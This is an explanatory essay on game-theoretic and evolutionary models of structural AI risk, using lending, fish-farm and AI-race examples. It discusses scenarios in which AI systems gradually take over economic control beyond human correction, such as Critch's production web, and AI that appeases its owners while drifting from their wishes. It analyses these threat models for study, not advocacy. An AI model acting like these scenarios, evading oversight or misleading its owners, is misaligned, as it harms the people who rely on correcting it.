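# Equilibrium models and selection models of structural AI risk

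## Background: structural risk and two ways to model it

Structural AI risk is the risk of harm from how AI changes the incentives and pressures on people, firms and states. This harm can occur without anyone intending it or being careless. One much-discussed example is a gradual loss of human control, where control means people's effective ability to steer and correct the institutions and AI systems they depend on. People can lose this ability while keeping formal authority. For example, a bank's directors may keep every legal power over a lending system that none of them can correct any longer.

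Two kinds of mathematical model can represent such a process. In an equilibrium model, each actor makes the choice that serves it best given what the others do, and the modeller looks for combinations of choices in which no actor could do better by changing only its own. In a selection model, the firms, practices or AI systems that do well under competition become more common, whether or not anyone plans it.

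### What makes a risk structural

The term "structural risk" goes back to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 essay *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They objected to the habit of sorting AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse is unethical use, and the clearest cases are malicious, such as faking video to disrupt politics. An accident is a system behaving in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. They argued that both categories direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, and so to remedies aimed at a single agent, such as punishing the user or improving the engineer. They proposed starting from the situation instead, because in many situations the level of risk would stay about the same even if one agent behaved differently. They compared this to studying an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking which event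 set it off.

AI and structure influence each other. If AI lets one state track another's missile submarines, the second state loses confidence that it could retaliate after a first strike, and even a defensively minded government then has reason to escalate early in a crisis. This can happen without any AI system taking part in the fighting. Existing pressures also shape how people build AI. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount, the engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit.

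The Uber case also shows that it can be unclear whether a harm counts as structural. Somebody switched off that brake, and one could reasonably call it negligent. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarks that "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. On that reading, the crash would not qualify. The definition above is looser. It says only that the harm does not require a negligent party, and anyone in those engineers' jobs would have faced the same pressures. But the looser definition also makes the concept's boundary less clear. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post that builds on the 2019 essay, accepts that the label could be reserved for risks where structural causes matter especially, but notes that this category has vague boundaries.

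*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's research plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches skilled people across most mental work), divides risks into misuse, mistakes, misalignment and structural risks. Misalignment is harm that an AI system knowingly causes against its developers' intent. Structural risks are those that no human or AI intends and whose causes stretch over so long a period that "in principle there is plenty of time to counteract" them. The plan lists gradual loss of control as an example, but leaves structural risks out of scope on the ground that a single technical solution is unlikely. The time condition fits gradual loss of control well but fits a nuclear crisis poorly, since a crisis can be over in days. Even with gradual loss of control, time to act helps only if somebody notices the problem and is able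 to respond.

*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools built for AI agents, predicts structural risks where agents replace human operators, because agents act faster, act more alike and leave people out. In March 2026 it described these risks as still mostly theoretical. That was a passing remark rather than a measurement, but it means that a model of structural risk is useful only if it makes predictions that later evidence could contradict.

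### A running case: lenders and their reviewers

Suppose many lenders compete for the same borrowers and all use AI to decide on loan applications. Each lender chooses how much human review to keep. Under heavy review, staff examine a large share of decisions before they take effect and can overturn them. Under light review, staff check a small sample afterwards.

The following figures are invented, and they take two lenders at a time. Each lender earns 8 (say, millions a year) before any effect of review. Heavy review costs it 2. A lender with light review answers applicants faster, and takes business worth 3 from a rival that still reviews heavily. Light review also lets errors through, and each lender that adopts it does damage worth 2 to both lenders, itself included, through bad loans and through borrowers' loss of trust in automated lending. An actor's payoff is what it receives under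 a given combination of choices, so the lender's own payoffs are these:

| | Rival keeps heavy review | Rival has light review |
|---|---|---|
| Lender keeps heavy review | 6 | 1 |
| Lender has light review | 9 | 4 |

An actor's best reply is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others choose. Light review is the best reply to a heavy-review rival (a payoff of 9 rather than 6) and to a light-review rival (4 rather than 1). A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. The only one here is light review by both lenders, which leaves each with 4 when both could have had 6. Economists call such an outcome Pareto-inferior because another feasible outcome is better for at least one actor and worse for none. Szabó and Fáth's *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of game theory written for physicists, uses the term "social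 dilemma" for a game whose single equilibrium is Pareto-inferior.

The case is structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense. A lender that returns to heavy review out of conscience drops from 4 to 1 and loses business to a competitor that reviews lightly. In a market of a hundred lenders, its decision changes almost nothing.

The result depends on the damage figure, which a modeller has to estimate. If it were above 5, each lender would keep heavy review without outside pressure. If it were below 1, both lenders would do better under light review than under heavy review, and the loss would fall on borrowers who could no longer get a wrong decision corrected. That outcome would not be Pareto-inferior, because restoring heavy review would leave the lenders worse off. A modeller who looks only for Pareto-inferior equilibria will therefore miss some ways people can lose control.

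A selection model does not need managers who calculate. It treats the hundred lenders as a population in which each belongs to a type, heavy-review or light-review. A type's fitness is the rate at which lenders retain, copy or expand it relative to its rivals, and selection is the change in the types' shares that results from differences in fitness. If nine in ten lenders start with heavy review and each competes with rivals at random, heavy-review lenders earn 5.5 on average and light-review lenders earn 8.5. Light review then spreads if profit funds growth or if lenders imitate whoever earns more. Because selection depends on relative success and the gap between the types stays at 3, light review keeps spreading even as the average across all lenders falls from 5.8 to 4.

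A higher payoff does not always mean higher fitness, however. If the light-review lenders pay out their profits to shareholders, and rivals never learn how they made them, the lenders get richer without becoming more numerous. Szabó and Fáth note that the replicator equation, the standard equation of selection, follows from the assumption that payoff translates directly into reproductive success, and that social and economic applications may need other rules. It is an empirical question whether firms, practices and AI models vary and pass on their traits as natural selection requires.

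### Two distinctions behind "equilibrium" and "evolution"

People who contrast equilibrium models with evolutionary models tend to conflate two distinctions. The first is whether a model is static or follows a situation as it changes. The second is whether it explains behaviour by foresight, with actors who work out the consequences of their choices, or by differential success, with types that spread because they do better. Either kind of explanation can appear in a static model or in one that follows change.

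Szabó and Fáth's history of the field helps explain how the two became linked. Classical game theory assumes players who know everyone's options and payoffs, reason without cost, and know that the others do the same. Such players can deduce the equilibrium at once, so theorists saw little need to ask how they would reach it. A theorist who gives up perfect rationality needs a rule for how people adjust, and that rule describes change over time. But forward-looking players can also act in a changing situation, and evolutionary theorists also have a static tool.

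Models of AI races often combine foresight with a single decision. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) let firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and find that above a critical market size firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. A game with several stages still counts as static here if the market goes through them only once. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), for example, a provider of a language model and the firms that build on it invest in safety, bargain over fees and then compete for sales.

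Foresight works differently when the situation changes over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change their development speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms race when the danger is low. When it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium but restraint still is, because each firm anticipates the danger and its rival's response.

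Evolutionary stability, introduced by the biologist John Maynard Smith, is the static tool for analyzing differential success. A population is evolutionarily stable if a rare newcomer of another type cannot invade it, and checking this requires no equation for change over time. Among the lenders, heavy review is not stable, because a lone light-review lender earns 9 while its competitors earn about 6. Light review is stable, because a lone heavy-review lender earns 1 while the others earn 4.

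In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2021) model how behavior changes over time by simulating 100 AI researchers who each follow or ignore an ethical norm. Two randomly chosen researchers compare payoffs, and one copies the other with a probability that rises with the other's payoff advantage. Occasionally, a researcher switches at random. For some settings, a mixture of followers and non-followers is stable, but the population still spends most of its time in a state where almost everyone ignores the norm, which a check for stability alone would not show.

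| | Foresight | Differential success |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. For the lenders: which combinations of review policies would no lender want to leave? | Maynard Smith's evolutionary stability, as in Szabó and Fáth. For the lenders: could one light-review lender gain a foothold in a heavy-review market? |
| Changing over time | Fudenberg and Koh. For the lenders: would a lender keep its reviewers today because it expects rivals to react tomorrow? | LaCroix and Mohseni. For the lenders: how does light review spread by imitation, and where does the market spend its time? |

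Equilibrium models and selection models often predict the same end points. Szabó and Fáth cite a general result that, for a large class of adjustment rules, the stable resting points of the process are Nash equilibria. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives an example in which, for a middle range of risk, "always safe" and "always unsafe" are both equilibria and both stable under selection. A forecast that lenders will end up with light review therefore does little to distinguish the two kinds of model.

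### Three tests for a model of eroding control

A model of eroding control should describe how the erosion happens and how fast. In *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, Pilditch (2024) criticizes work on society's overreliance on AI for focusing on the point of dependence and paying less attention to the chain of events that leads there. The lenders' payoff table has the same gap. It fits a market that gives up heavy review in two years as well as it fits one that takes thirty, and a regulator would want to know which to expect. To estimate the speed, the modeller has to add facts that the payoffs do not contain, such as how often lenders replace their software and how quickly borrowers switch lenders.

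In the model so far, years of neglect don't make the loss harder to reverse. If the regulator charges every light-review lender a yearly fee above 3, heavy review becomes the better choice, and when the fee ends, light review becomes the better choice again. But people fear that reviewers will leave, skills will fade, and records will take a form that only software can read. The model could reflect this if a lender that had dismissed its reviewers had to pay 5 a year for heavy review instead of 2. A fee just above 3 would have kept the old department in place, but the fee would have to exceed 6 to bring review back.

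To meet this test, a model must include something that accumulates or decays. Adding time is not enough, because the outcome of a selection model with the original payoffs also reverses when the fee is introduced, as long as a few heavy-review lenders survive for others to copy. A model of foresight can include accumulation or decay as easily as a model of selection can. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, for example, capability never shrinks, so a firm that pauses too late keeps running the risk until safety research catches up.

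The remaining test is whether the model identifies who or what is changing. Suppose the share of loan decisions with human review falls from 90 to 50 per cent. Every lender may have cut its review staff. Or perhaps no lender changed its practice, and those with heavy review lost customers or closed. Or the lenders may all buy from one software vendor, which kept developing the versions that needed least supervision because those sold best. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns of this third kind of pressure on AI agents, where the choices of those who train, deploy and use them can favour undesirable behaviour. A fee on lenders directly affects their staffing decisions but reaches the vendor only through its customers, and a rule for the vendor would do little about lenders that are cutting reviewers for their own reasons. The market-wide percentage is the same in each case, but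 yearly records of each lender's review practice and software version would distinguish them.

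## Turning the informal arguments into claims a model can test

The best-known arguments that AI could erode human control without anyone intending it appear in essays and stories. To model one of them, a researcher has to decide who is competing, how the competitors differ, how successful traits get passed on, and what people lose. The writers seldom spell this out. They also switch freely between explaining the loss of control by competitors' best replies to one another and explaining it by selection.

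### Alexander's multipolar traps

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues that a system can persist without anyone keeping it going, even when everybody in it hates it. He describes the system as a demon called Moloch, a name he takes from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, to show how little it resembles an agent. His examples are multipolar traps, in which competition makes every party give up something they all value, because whoever keeps it falls behind.

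One example, set in an imaginary country, involves hardly any competition. Everyone there must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and unite to kill anyone who refuses, objects or fails to enforce the rules. As long as citizens expect the others to enforce the rules, each citizen's best reply is to obey. No type of citizen is spreading at another's expense. If everyone stopped at once, nobody would have a reason to start again. The lenders' trap is harder to leave, because a lender that breaks a joint promise to keep heavy review earns 9 instead of 6.

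Alexander's fish farms work more like the lenders. A thousand farms share a lake, and each earns $1,000 a month before pollution. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's profit by $1. A filter stops a farm's waste and costs $300 a month. If *k* farms run without filters, each of them earns 1,000 − *k* dollars and each farm with a filter earns 700 − *k*. A farmer who disconnects his filter saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he gains $299 whatever the others do. In the only equilibrium, all thousand farms pollute and earn nothing, although each would earn $700 if they all used filters.

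Alexander states this best-reply version when he says that a self-interested farmer never has a reason to use a filter, but the story he tells is about copying. A farmer called Steve disconnects his filter, the others see that he earns $999 while they earn $699, and they disconnect theirs. Farmers can copy one another without calculating anything, as long as they can see one another's profits.

With Alexander's figures, both versions end with a polluted lake, but changing one figure leads them to different outcomes. Suppose each farm's waste cost every farm $400 a month, including the polluter. A farmer who calculated his own profit would keep his filter, since disconnecting it would save him $300 but cost him $400. If Steve disconnected anyway, he would earn $600 and everyone else $300. Farmers who copy the top earner would then disconnect their filters too, even though each disconnection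 makes everyone poorer, because the damage falls on all farms equally and polluters still earn $300 more than the rest.

Another of Alexander's examples works by selection alone and needs no calculation or copying. Rats settle on an island full of food and have time to make art. Once the island is full, some rats in each generation starve. A sect that gives up art to look for food loses slightly fewer of its members, and after enough generations no rat makes art. A rat that would rather starve than give up art doesn't change the outcome, because it leaves fewer descendants.

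Alexander presents all of these as the same kind of trap. *Notes From Moloch*, a reader's summary of the essay, sorts them into prisoner's dilemmas, which have the same structure as the lenders' game, and races to the bottom, such as the rats' race. This nearly matches the distinction between best replies and selection, but the fish farms belong in both categories.

The difference affects how well one objection works. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, traces Alexander's pessimism to an assumption that people are completely selfish, and suggests that the outlook would change if they were only 95 per cent selfish. This could mean that a farmer counts a dollar lost by any other farmer as five cents of his own. Disconnecting his filter costs the other 999 farms $999 between them, which he would count as about $50, so he would still disconnect to gain $299. To keep the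 filter, he would need to count each dollar as about 30 cents. In other traps, 5 per cent might be enough. But kindness, however strong, affects only what farmers choose. A farmer who keeps his filter out of kindness still earns $300 less than a neighbour who disconnects, and if the more profitable farms expand or buy up the rest, kind farmers become rarer.

Alexander also lists things that limit traps, including spare resources, physical limits and coordination, and he expects technology to weaken them. Spare resources matter most for a selection model, because a heavy-review lender that earns less than its rivals can carry on indefinitely if it only has to cover its costs. It disappears only if falling behind means closing, being bought, or copying its rivals.

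### Bostrom's evolutionary future

Ten years earlier, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a version of the argument that relies only on selection. In it, future minds, including human minds copied into software, compete with one another. They differ in how much time and wealth they spend on things they value for their own sake, such as play, friendship and art. Minds that spend less on these have more left for making copies of themselves. In one of his scenarios, a life of work without enjoyment replaces every other way of life. In another, minds hand over one mental function after another to specialised software until nobody conscious is left, although the economy keeps producing.

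Bostrom argues that even if almost everyone refused to give up what they value, the few who gave it up would become the majority if they multiplied faster. He therefore doubts that persuasion or good individual choices would be enough. Under some conditions, he argues, the only remedy is a worldwide policy that changes which traits lead to reproductive success. His argument depends on how much growth a mind gives up by spending on what it enjoys, which he does not measure.

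### Critch's production web

The main story in Critch's (2021) *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the production web, brings the argument closer to existing companies. It begins with software that recommends business decisions and soon does most of managers' work. Companies that keep human decision-makers fall behind. The mostly automated companies trade with one another faster than people can follow, and eventually their network, which includes materials, construction and utilities, can run without outside inputs. Goods become so cheap that nobody can prove in court that consumers have been harmed. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on these companies for basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies then use up farmland,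 drinking water and oxygen.

Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that keep up by automating themselves, and the ending stays the same. He calls this kind of process robust and agent-agnostic, and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who leads. In the production web, competitive pressure keeps the process on course by rewarding faster production and eliminating slower production, including production by people.

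Both selection and equilibrium can explain the effects of this pressure. In the original story, automated alternatives replace the banks that people run, which is selection among financial institutions. In the retelling, some banks automate to keep their customers, which is a best reply. Countries with loose rules attract companies and boom, while those with strict rules either loosen them, which is a best reply, or lose importance, which is selection. Selection also shaped the software, because developers tuned it until it produced profitable business practices, though no one could read what goals it had acquired.

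Critch's argument does not depend on whether the banks automate or go under, because either way the financial system ends up automated. The distinction would matter to a government looking for a remedy, because a subsidy could keep human-run banks from going under but would not stop a solvent bank from automating.

Critch wrote the same ending for each of the stories, so they are not evidence that the process is robust. A modeller can test robustness by changing the order in which jobs become automated, or removing the leading company, and seeing whether people end up with the same amount of control. If the order matters, early decisions about which jobs to automate deserve more attention than Critch's argument implies.

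### The cost of staying aligned

In the comments on Critch's post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked why the shareholders in the story do so badly. If a company's AI is aligned, meaning that it tries to do what the company's owners want, the company can still automate fully, join the same network of trades and produce as efficiently as any other. It can then spend the proceeds on whatever its shareholders care about. Competition pushes companies to produce a lot, but that does not explain why the product stops going to their owners. Christiano concluded that the AI systems in the story must be misaligned in the ordinary sense, and that making each system do what its owner wants would remove most of the danger.

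Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees and that competition reduces it. In his example, the AI running a company at first checks its decisions with the board. This slows the company down, so the board tells the AI to go ahead without them. The AI warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, and the board accepts that. Every board would prefer that all boards slowed down, but they fail to agree on it. Christiano did not accept that this AI was aligned. In his view, a system that keeps its owners content with each decision while drifting away from what they want is a standard case of misalignment.

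Part of this dispute is over a word, but another commenter found a factual question behind it, which is how much work a check takes. If a small team can correct an AI's decisions in a couple of days, the AI was only slightly misaligned, and a company that skips the check has given in to competitive pressure. If checking takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, then nobody yet knows how to align it, and technical research would help more than an agreement between company boards to compete less.

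Christiano also considered how much a careful investor loses by reinvesting less. In his example, investors on average reinvest 99 per cent of their income, while one who cares about human welfare reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the careful investor's share of it would have fallen by about half. The result depends on how reinvestment affects growth. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction reinvested, the careful investor's wealth grows about 4 per cent more slowly than the others'. When the others' wealth has grown *G*-fold, an investor whose wealth grows more slowly by a fraction *c* keeps *G*<sup>−*c*</sup> of their original share. With *c* at 0.04 and *G* at 10,000, the careful investor keeps 69 per cent, a smaller loss than Christiano estimated.

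The result is very sensitive to *c*. If staying aligned slows growth by 1 per cent, the careful owner keeps 91 per cent of its share over the same period. If growth slows by 20 per cent, it keeps 16 per cent, and if growth slows by 50 per cent, it keeps 1 per cent. Christiano has to assume that the slowdown is small and steady, and that it stays small as AI systems become more capable. Critch has to assume either that the slowdown is large or that small differences have large effects, as they would, for example, if the fastest bidder won every contract. Critch proposed another route, in which people who care about human welfare find that the easiest way to gain influence is to copy, or invest in, organisations that care only about power. Christiano asked why those organisations would have been better at gaining influence to begin with, and the exchange did not settle the point.

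The objection has a gap whatever the size of *c*, because a company can serve its shareholders faithfully and still harm everyone else. It can even harm its shareholders, as a fish farmer harms himself, if it causes only a tiny part of the damage and other companies cause the rest. Critch relied on this when he called the outcome a failure of bargaining. Christiano agreed that aligned systems would not automatically bargain well, but thought they would face much the same coordination problems as people do. Another commenter argued that honest AI advisers would warn governments of a coming catastrophe, and that the few governments able to force a slowdown would have every reason to agree on one. That is plausible for a visible threat of extinction, but less so for a slow loss of control, where there may be no moment at which an adviser's forecast becomes alarming.

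The lenders' game with low damage illustrates the remaining dispute, because Christiano's point would hold there for the lenders' owners but not for their borrowers.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from companies to the economy, culture and the state. They think these systems serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need people to do the work. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been there. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of economic output, and labour has received about 60 per cent of output for over a century. If AI systems did most of the work, people would lose their wages and much of their influence over what the economy produces.

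The authors use both explanations for the economy. Firms face incentives to hand decisions to AI, and, according to the paper's summary, "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." The authors add a mechanism that depends on foresight. Firms and workers who expect AI to take over a task stop investing in the skills for it, so AI takes it over sooner. A selection model in which types spread only after they have succeeded would leave this out, because people are reacting to something that has not happened yet.

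Their account of culture is evolutionary. Ideas and practices compete for followers, and some spread even though they harm the people who hold them. Until now that harm has had a limit, because an idea that ruined its community lost the people who could pass it on. The limit weakens once AI systems can create and spread ideas themselves. Their example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. This is decent evidence that a cultural pattern can persist through AI systems, but poor evidence that harmful patterns outcompete others, since commercial developers now usually adjust their models to suppress this one,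 according to the same account.

The argument about the state relies mostly on best replies. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, which gives citizens leverage. Kulveit and colleagues compare a heavily automated state to countries that live off oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and so have less need to listen to them. Such a government has a reason to concede less even if it has no rivals. Competition between states adds to the pressure, because a country that keeps people in charge of defence or administration may fall behind one that does not.

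| Argument | Who competes | What varies | How it persists | What people lose | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander, fish farms | Farms on one lake | Use of a filter | Habit and copying | Clean water and profit | Both |
| Alexander, rats | Sects of rats | Time spent on art | Descent | Art (the rats' loss) | Selection |
| Bostrom | Future minds | Spending on things valued for their own sake | Copying of minds | Enjoyment, perhaps consciousness | Selection |
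| Critch | Companies, banks, countries | Degree of automation | Company practice, trained software | Control, then survival | Both |
| Kulveit and colleagues, economy | Firms | Authority given to AI | Company practice, lost skills | Income and economic influence | Both |
| Kulveit and colleagues, culture | Ideas and practices | Ease of spreading through AI | Repetition, training data | Influence over culture | Selection |
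| Kulveit and colleagues, state | Governments | Reliance on citizens | Laws and institutions | Political leverage | Mostly best replies |

*Gradual Disempowerment* mainly adds the connection between these systems. Companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which lets them automate further. Attempts to correct one system can weaken another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays citizens an income, it repairs some of the economic damage but makes citizens dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

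Effects that reinforce one another can still level off. Suppose each point of control that people lose in the economy leads them to lose half a point in politics, each point lost in politics leads to half a point lost in culture, and each point lost in culture leads to half a point lost in the economy. After an initial loss of one point in the economy, the first round adds an eighth of a point, and after many rounds the total economic loss settles at about 1.14 points. If each link passed on 1.1 points instead of half a point, the first round would add 1.33 points, and the losses would grow until something outside the loop stopped them. The figures are invented, but in any loop like this one, each round adds more than the last only if the effects multiply to more than one. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think that each link exists, but their conclusion also requires the links to be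 strong.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) does simulate a connected process of this kind. Sahoo reports that people's capacity to contest decisions falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with common safeguards. This is a short, single-author workshop paper, and its time estimates come from the simulation, not from measurements of real institutions. Sahoo also calls the end state a "rational equilibrium", but showing that a process settles down does not show that anyone's choice is a best reply, because feedback can bring a system to rest in a state where some actors would still gain by changing their behaviour.

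### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out most of what societies do when a technology threatens them. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues use only feedback that makes the loss worse. People also act on their interpretations of events, even wrong ones, as when a false rumour sets off a bank run. They organise, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811–12 and as Hollywood writers did when they struck over AI in 2023. Some resist just because they feel a freedom is under threat. Countries with different institutions also adopt AI at different speeds. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the case where people's reactions to an expected AI breakthrough become strong enough to redirect AI development, possibly before the breakthrough arrives.

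The criticism is fair when applied to the production web, which covers people's failed efforts to get a shutdown in one sentence. It is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss protest, regulation, taxes on AI revenue and cultural norms against excessive autonomy, and explain why they expect each to weaken. For example, automated police could predict and prevent unrest, and companies would have more reason to evade a rule the more it reduced their profits. Jedlička acknowledges that they touch on revolt, but he does not show that their reasons for expecting it to fail are wrong.

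His historical cases don't settle how strong resistance would be, either. He notes that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect. Strikes work because employers need the strikers. If twice as many people became willing to strike, but automation cut what each could withhold by two-thirds, their combined pressure would fall by a third. Resistance could still succeed if it came early, or if it used votes, courts or sabotage, which depend less on people's labour.

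Some of Jedlička's mechanisms would even support the gradual account. He includes lock-in, the tendency of early choices to become hard to reverse, which would help to make a loss of control last. He also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a bloc to defend it. Differences between countries could shelter some populations for a long time. But selection also requires such differences, and they would start the process if lightly regulated countries outgrew the others. Whether the cautious countries survive would again depend on how much caution slows their growth.

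So the critique rules out little more than a model in which people never respond. Jedlička says he is not offering a complete predictive model, and he accepts that a gradual loss might continue for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted it. A modeller can meet his objection by adding a response that grows as people notice their loss, and then asking when that response becomes strong enough to matter.

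### The claims

Each of the following can fail in a model, and each names the result that would count against it.

1. Giving AI more authority pays for each actor whatever its rivals do. The lenders' figures satisfy this. A level of adoption among rivals at which keeping authority paid better would refute it.

2. Actors that give AI more authority become more common, because they grow faster, survive longer or attract imitators. This fails if their extra profit never turns into any of these. A case like the lake with $400 of damage, where copying spreads a choice that is nobody's best reply, separates this claim from the previous one.

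3. Keeping human control slows growth enough to push careful actors to the margins. If the drag is 1 per cent or less, they keep over nine-tenths of their share through a 10,000-fold expansion, and the claim fails unless the market gives everything to the fastest or the careful start copying the careless.

4. People end up with the same degree of control whichever jobs become automated first and whichever single company drops out. Different endings from different orders would refute Critch's claim of robustness.

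5. Control erodes even when every AI system does what its owner wants. To test this, a modeller sets misalignment to zero and leaves competition in place. If the erosion stops, Christiano's objection holds. If it continues, the model should show who is harmed, the owners or people outside the company.

6. The economy, culture and the state lose more human control when they are connected than when each is modelled alone, and the effects multiply to more than one around the loop. If they multiply to less than one, the connections make the loss larger but do not cause it to run away.

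7. People's leverage declines faster than their willingness to resist grows. If a model with realistic delays has resistance taking effect while governments and employers still need people, then Jedlička is right that the gradual path breaks off.

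## Building the equilibrium model

A modeller can use a payoff table to check whether each actor benefits from giving AI more authority, whatever its rivals do. To build the table, the modeller names the actors, lists what each can do, and writes down what each receives under every combination of choices. The modeller then marks each actor's best reply to every combination of the others' choices, identifies the Nash equilibria, and checks whether all the actors would prefer some other outcome.

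Setting the payoffs takes the most judgement. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI keeps making work cheaper to automate, while the cost of checking that work stays tied to human time. Firms can then profit from leaving output unchecked, while much of the risk falls on others. For the lenders, the saving from light review would grow over the years, and borrowers would bear part of the damage. Borrowers make no choice in the game, so the table has no row for them, and the modeller has to track the effects on them separately.

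### A two-firm race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) supplies payoffs for a race between AI developers. Two firms work through rounds of development towards a large prize, such as dominance in some field of AI. Each firm either takes safety precautions in every round or skips them all. Precautions can stand for any check that slows a firm down, including the human review that the lenders give up. Skipping them makes a firm *s* times as fast. The firm that finishes first wins the prize, and firms that finish together share it. But a firm that skips precautions has a probability *p* of suffering a setback and losing everything it has earned.

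In their main example the prize is 10,000 and a careful firm needs 100 rounds, so the prize is worth 100 a round. With *s* at 1.5, an unsafe firm finishes in two-thirds of the time, which raises the prize to 150 a round if no setback occurs. A firm's own payoffs per round are roughly these:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is safe | 50 | 0 |
| Firm is unsafe | 150(1 − *p*) | 75(1 − *p*) |

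Han and colleagues also include sales worth 4 a round, which the firms share, and a cost of 1 a round for precautions. With these included and no inspections, the four payoffs become 51, 0.6, 152.4(1 − *p*) and 77(1 − *p*), so the rounded table is a close approximation.

Both firms prefer a safe race to an unsafe one when 50 is more than 75(1 − *p*), which means *p* is above 0.33. For a speed advantage of *s*, the threshold is 1 − 1/*s*. But a safe race is an equilibrium only if neither firm gains by skipping precautions alone. That requires 50 to be at least 150(1 − *p*), so *p* must be at least 0.67, or 1 − 1/(2*s*) in general. The second threshold is higher because a firm that skips precautions alone gains speed and also takes its rival's half of the prize.

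| Setback probability | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 75 | 37.5 | Both unsafe |
| 0.7 | 50 | 45 | 22.5 | Both safe, or both unsafe |
| 0.9 | 50 | 15 | 7.5 | Both safe, or both unsafe |

At 0.5, the race has the same structure as the lenders' game. Each firm does better by skipping precautions, whatever its rival does, and both end up with 37.5 when they could have had 50. At 0.7, a firm no longer does better by skipping them if its rival is careful. The firms can still end up in an unsafe race, because a careful firm with an unsafe rival gets nothing. This remains true at 0.9, where an unsafe race leaves each firm with 7.5.

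At these higher risks, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. At a risk of 0.7, taking precautions is better only if the firm thinks its rival is at least 82 per cent likely to take them too. At 0.9, that threshold falls to 18 per cent. Greater danger therefore makes restraint easier to agree on, but two firms that completely distrust each other will race at either level.

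The effect of a fine on skipping precautions also depends on where the firms start. With *p* at 0.5, a fine above 25 a round keeps two safe firms safe, because a firm that skipped precautions while the other stayed safe would then earn less than 50. Two firms already racing would keep racing until the fine exceeded 37.5. Inspections alone have little effect in this race, because in the model a firm caught skipping precautions loses only that round's sales.

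Below a *p* of 0.33, both firms prefer the unsafe race. At 0.2, each earns 60 from it. Han and colleagues call this the innovation zone and warn that safety rules there could lower welfare. But they measure welfare by the competitors' average payoff. At 0.2, the unsafe race earns the two firms a combined 20 more than a safe one and causes 0.4 setbacks on average, so it would do more harm than good if each setback cost the public more than 50. Han and colleagues also consider the case where one firm's setback hurts its rival, and find that this changes little in a short race, because a careful firm that is losing has almost nothing left to lose.

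The outcome changes if the prize is far away. In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 a round, and ordinary sales matter more. Without inspections, two safe firms earn about 1 each, and two unsafe firms earn 2(1 − *p*) each. A safe firm with an unsafe rival earns 0.6, since it still has customers, and its rival earns 2.4(1 − *p*). Once *p* exceeds 0.7, taking precautions is the best reply even to an unsafe rival, and a safe race is the only equilibrium. So a modeller who wants to know whether competition will erode human review should first find out what happens to a firm that falls behind. Most lenders survive losing some business to a faster competitor, so the long race describes them better.

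### More teams and more information

Adding competitors makes restraint harder to sustain. If all *N* firms take precautions, each receives 1/*N* of the prize, but if just one firm skips them, it still takes the whole prize. The probability at which a safe race becomes an equilibrium rises to 1 − 1/(*Ns*), which is 0.87 with five firms and 0.93 with ten. The probability at which all the firms would prefer a safe race stays at 0.33.

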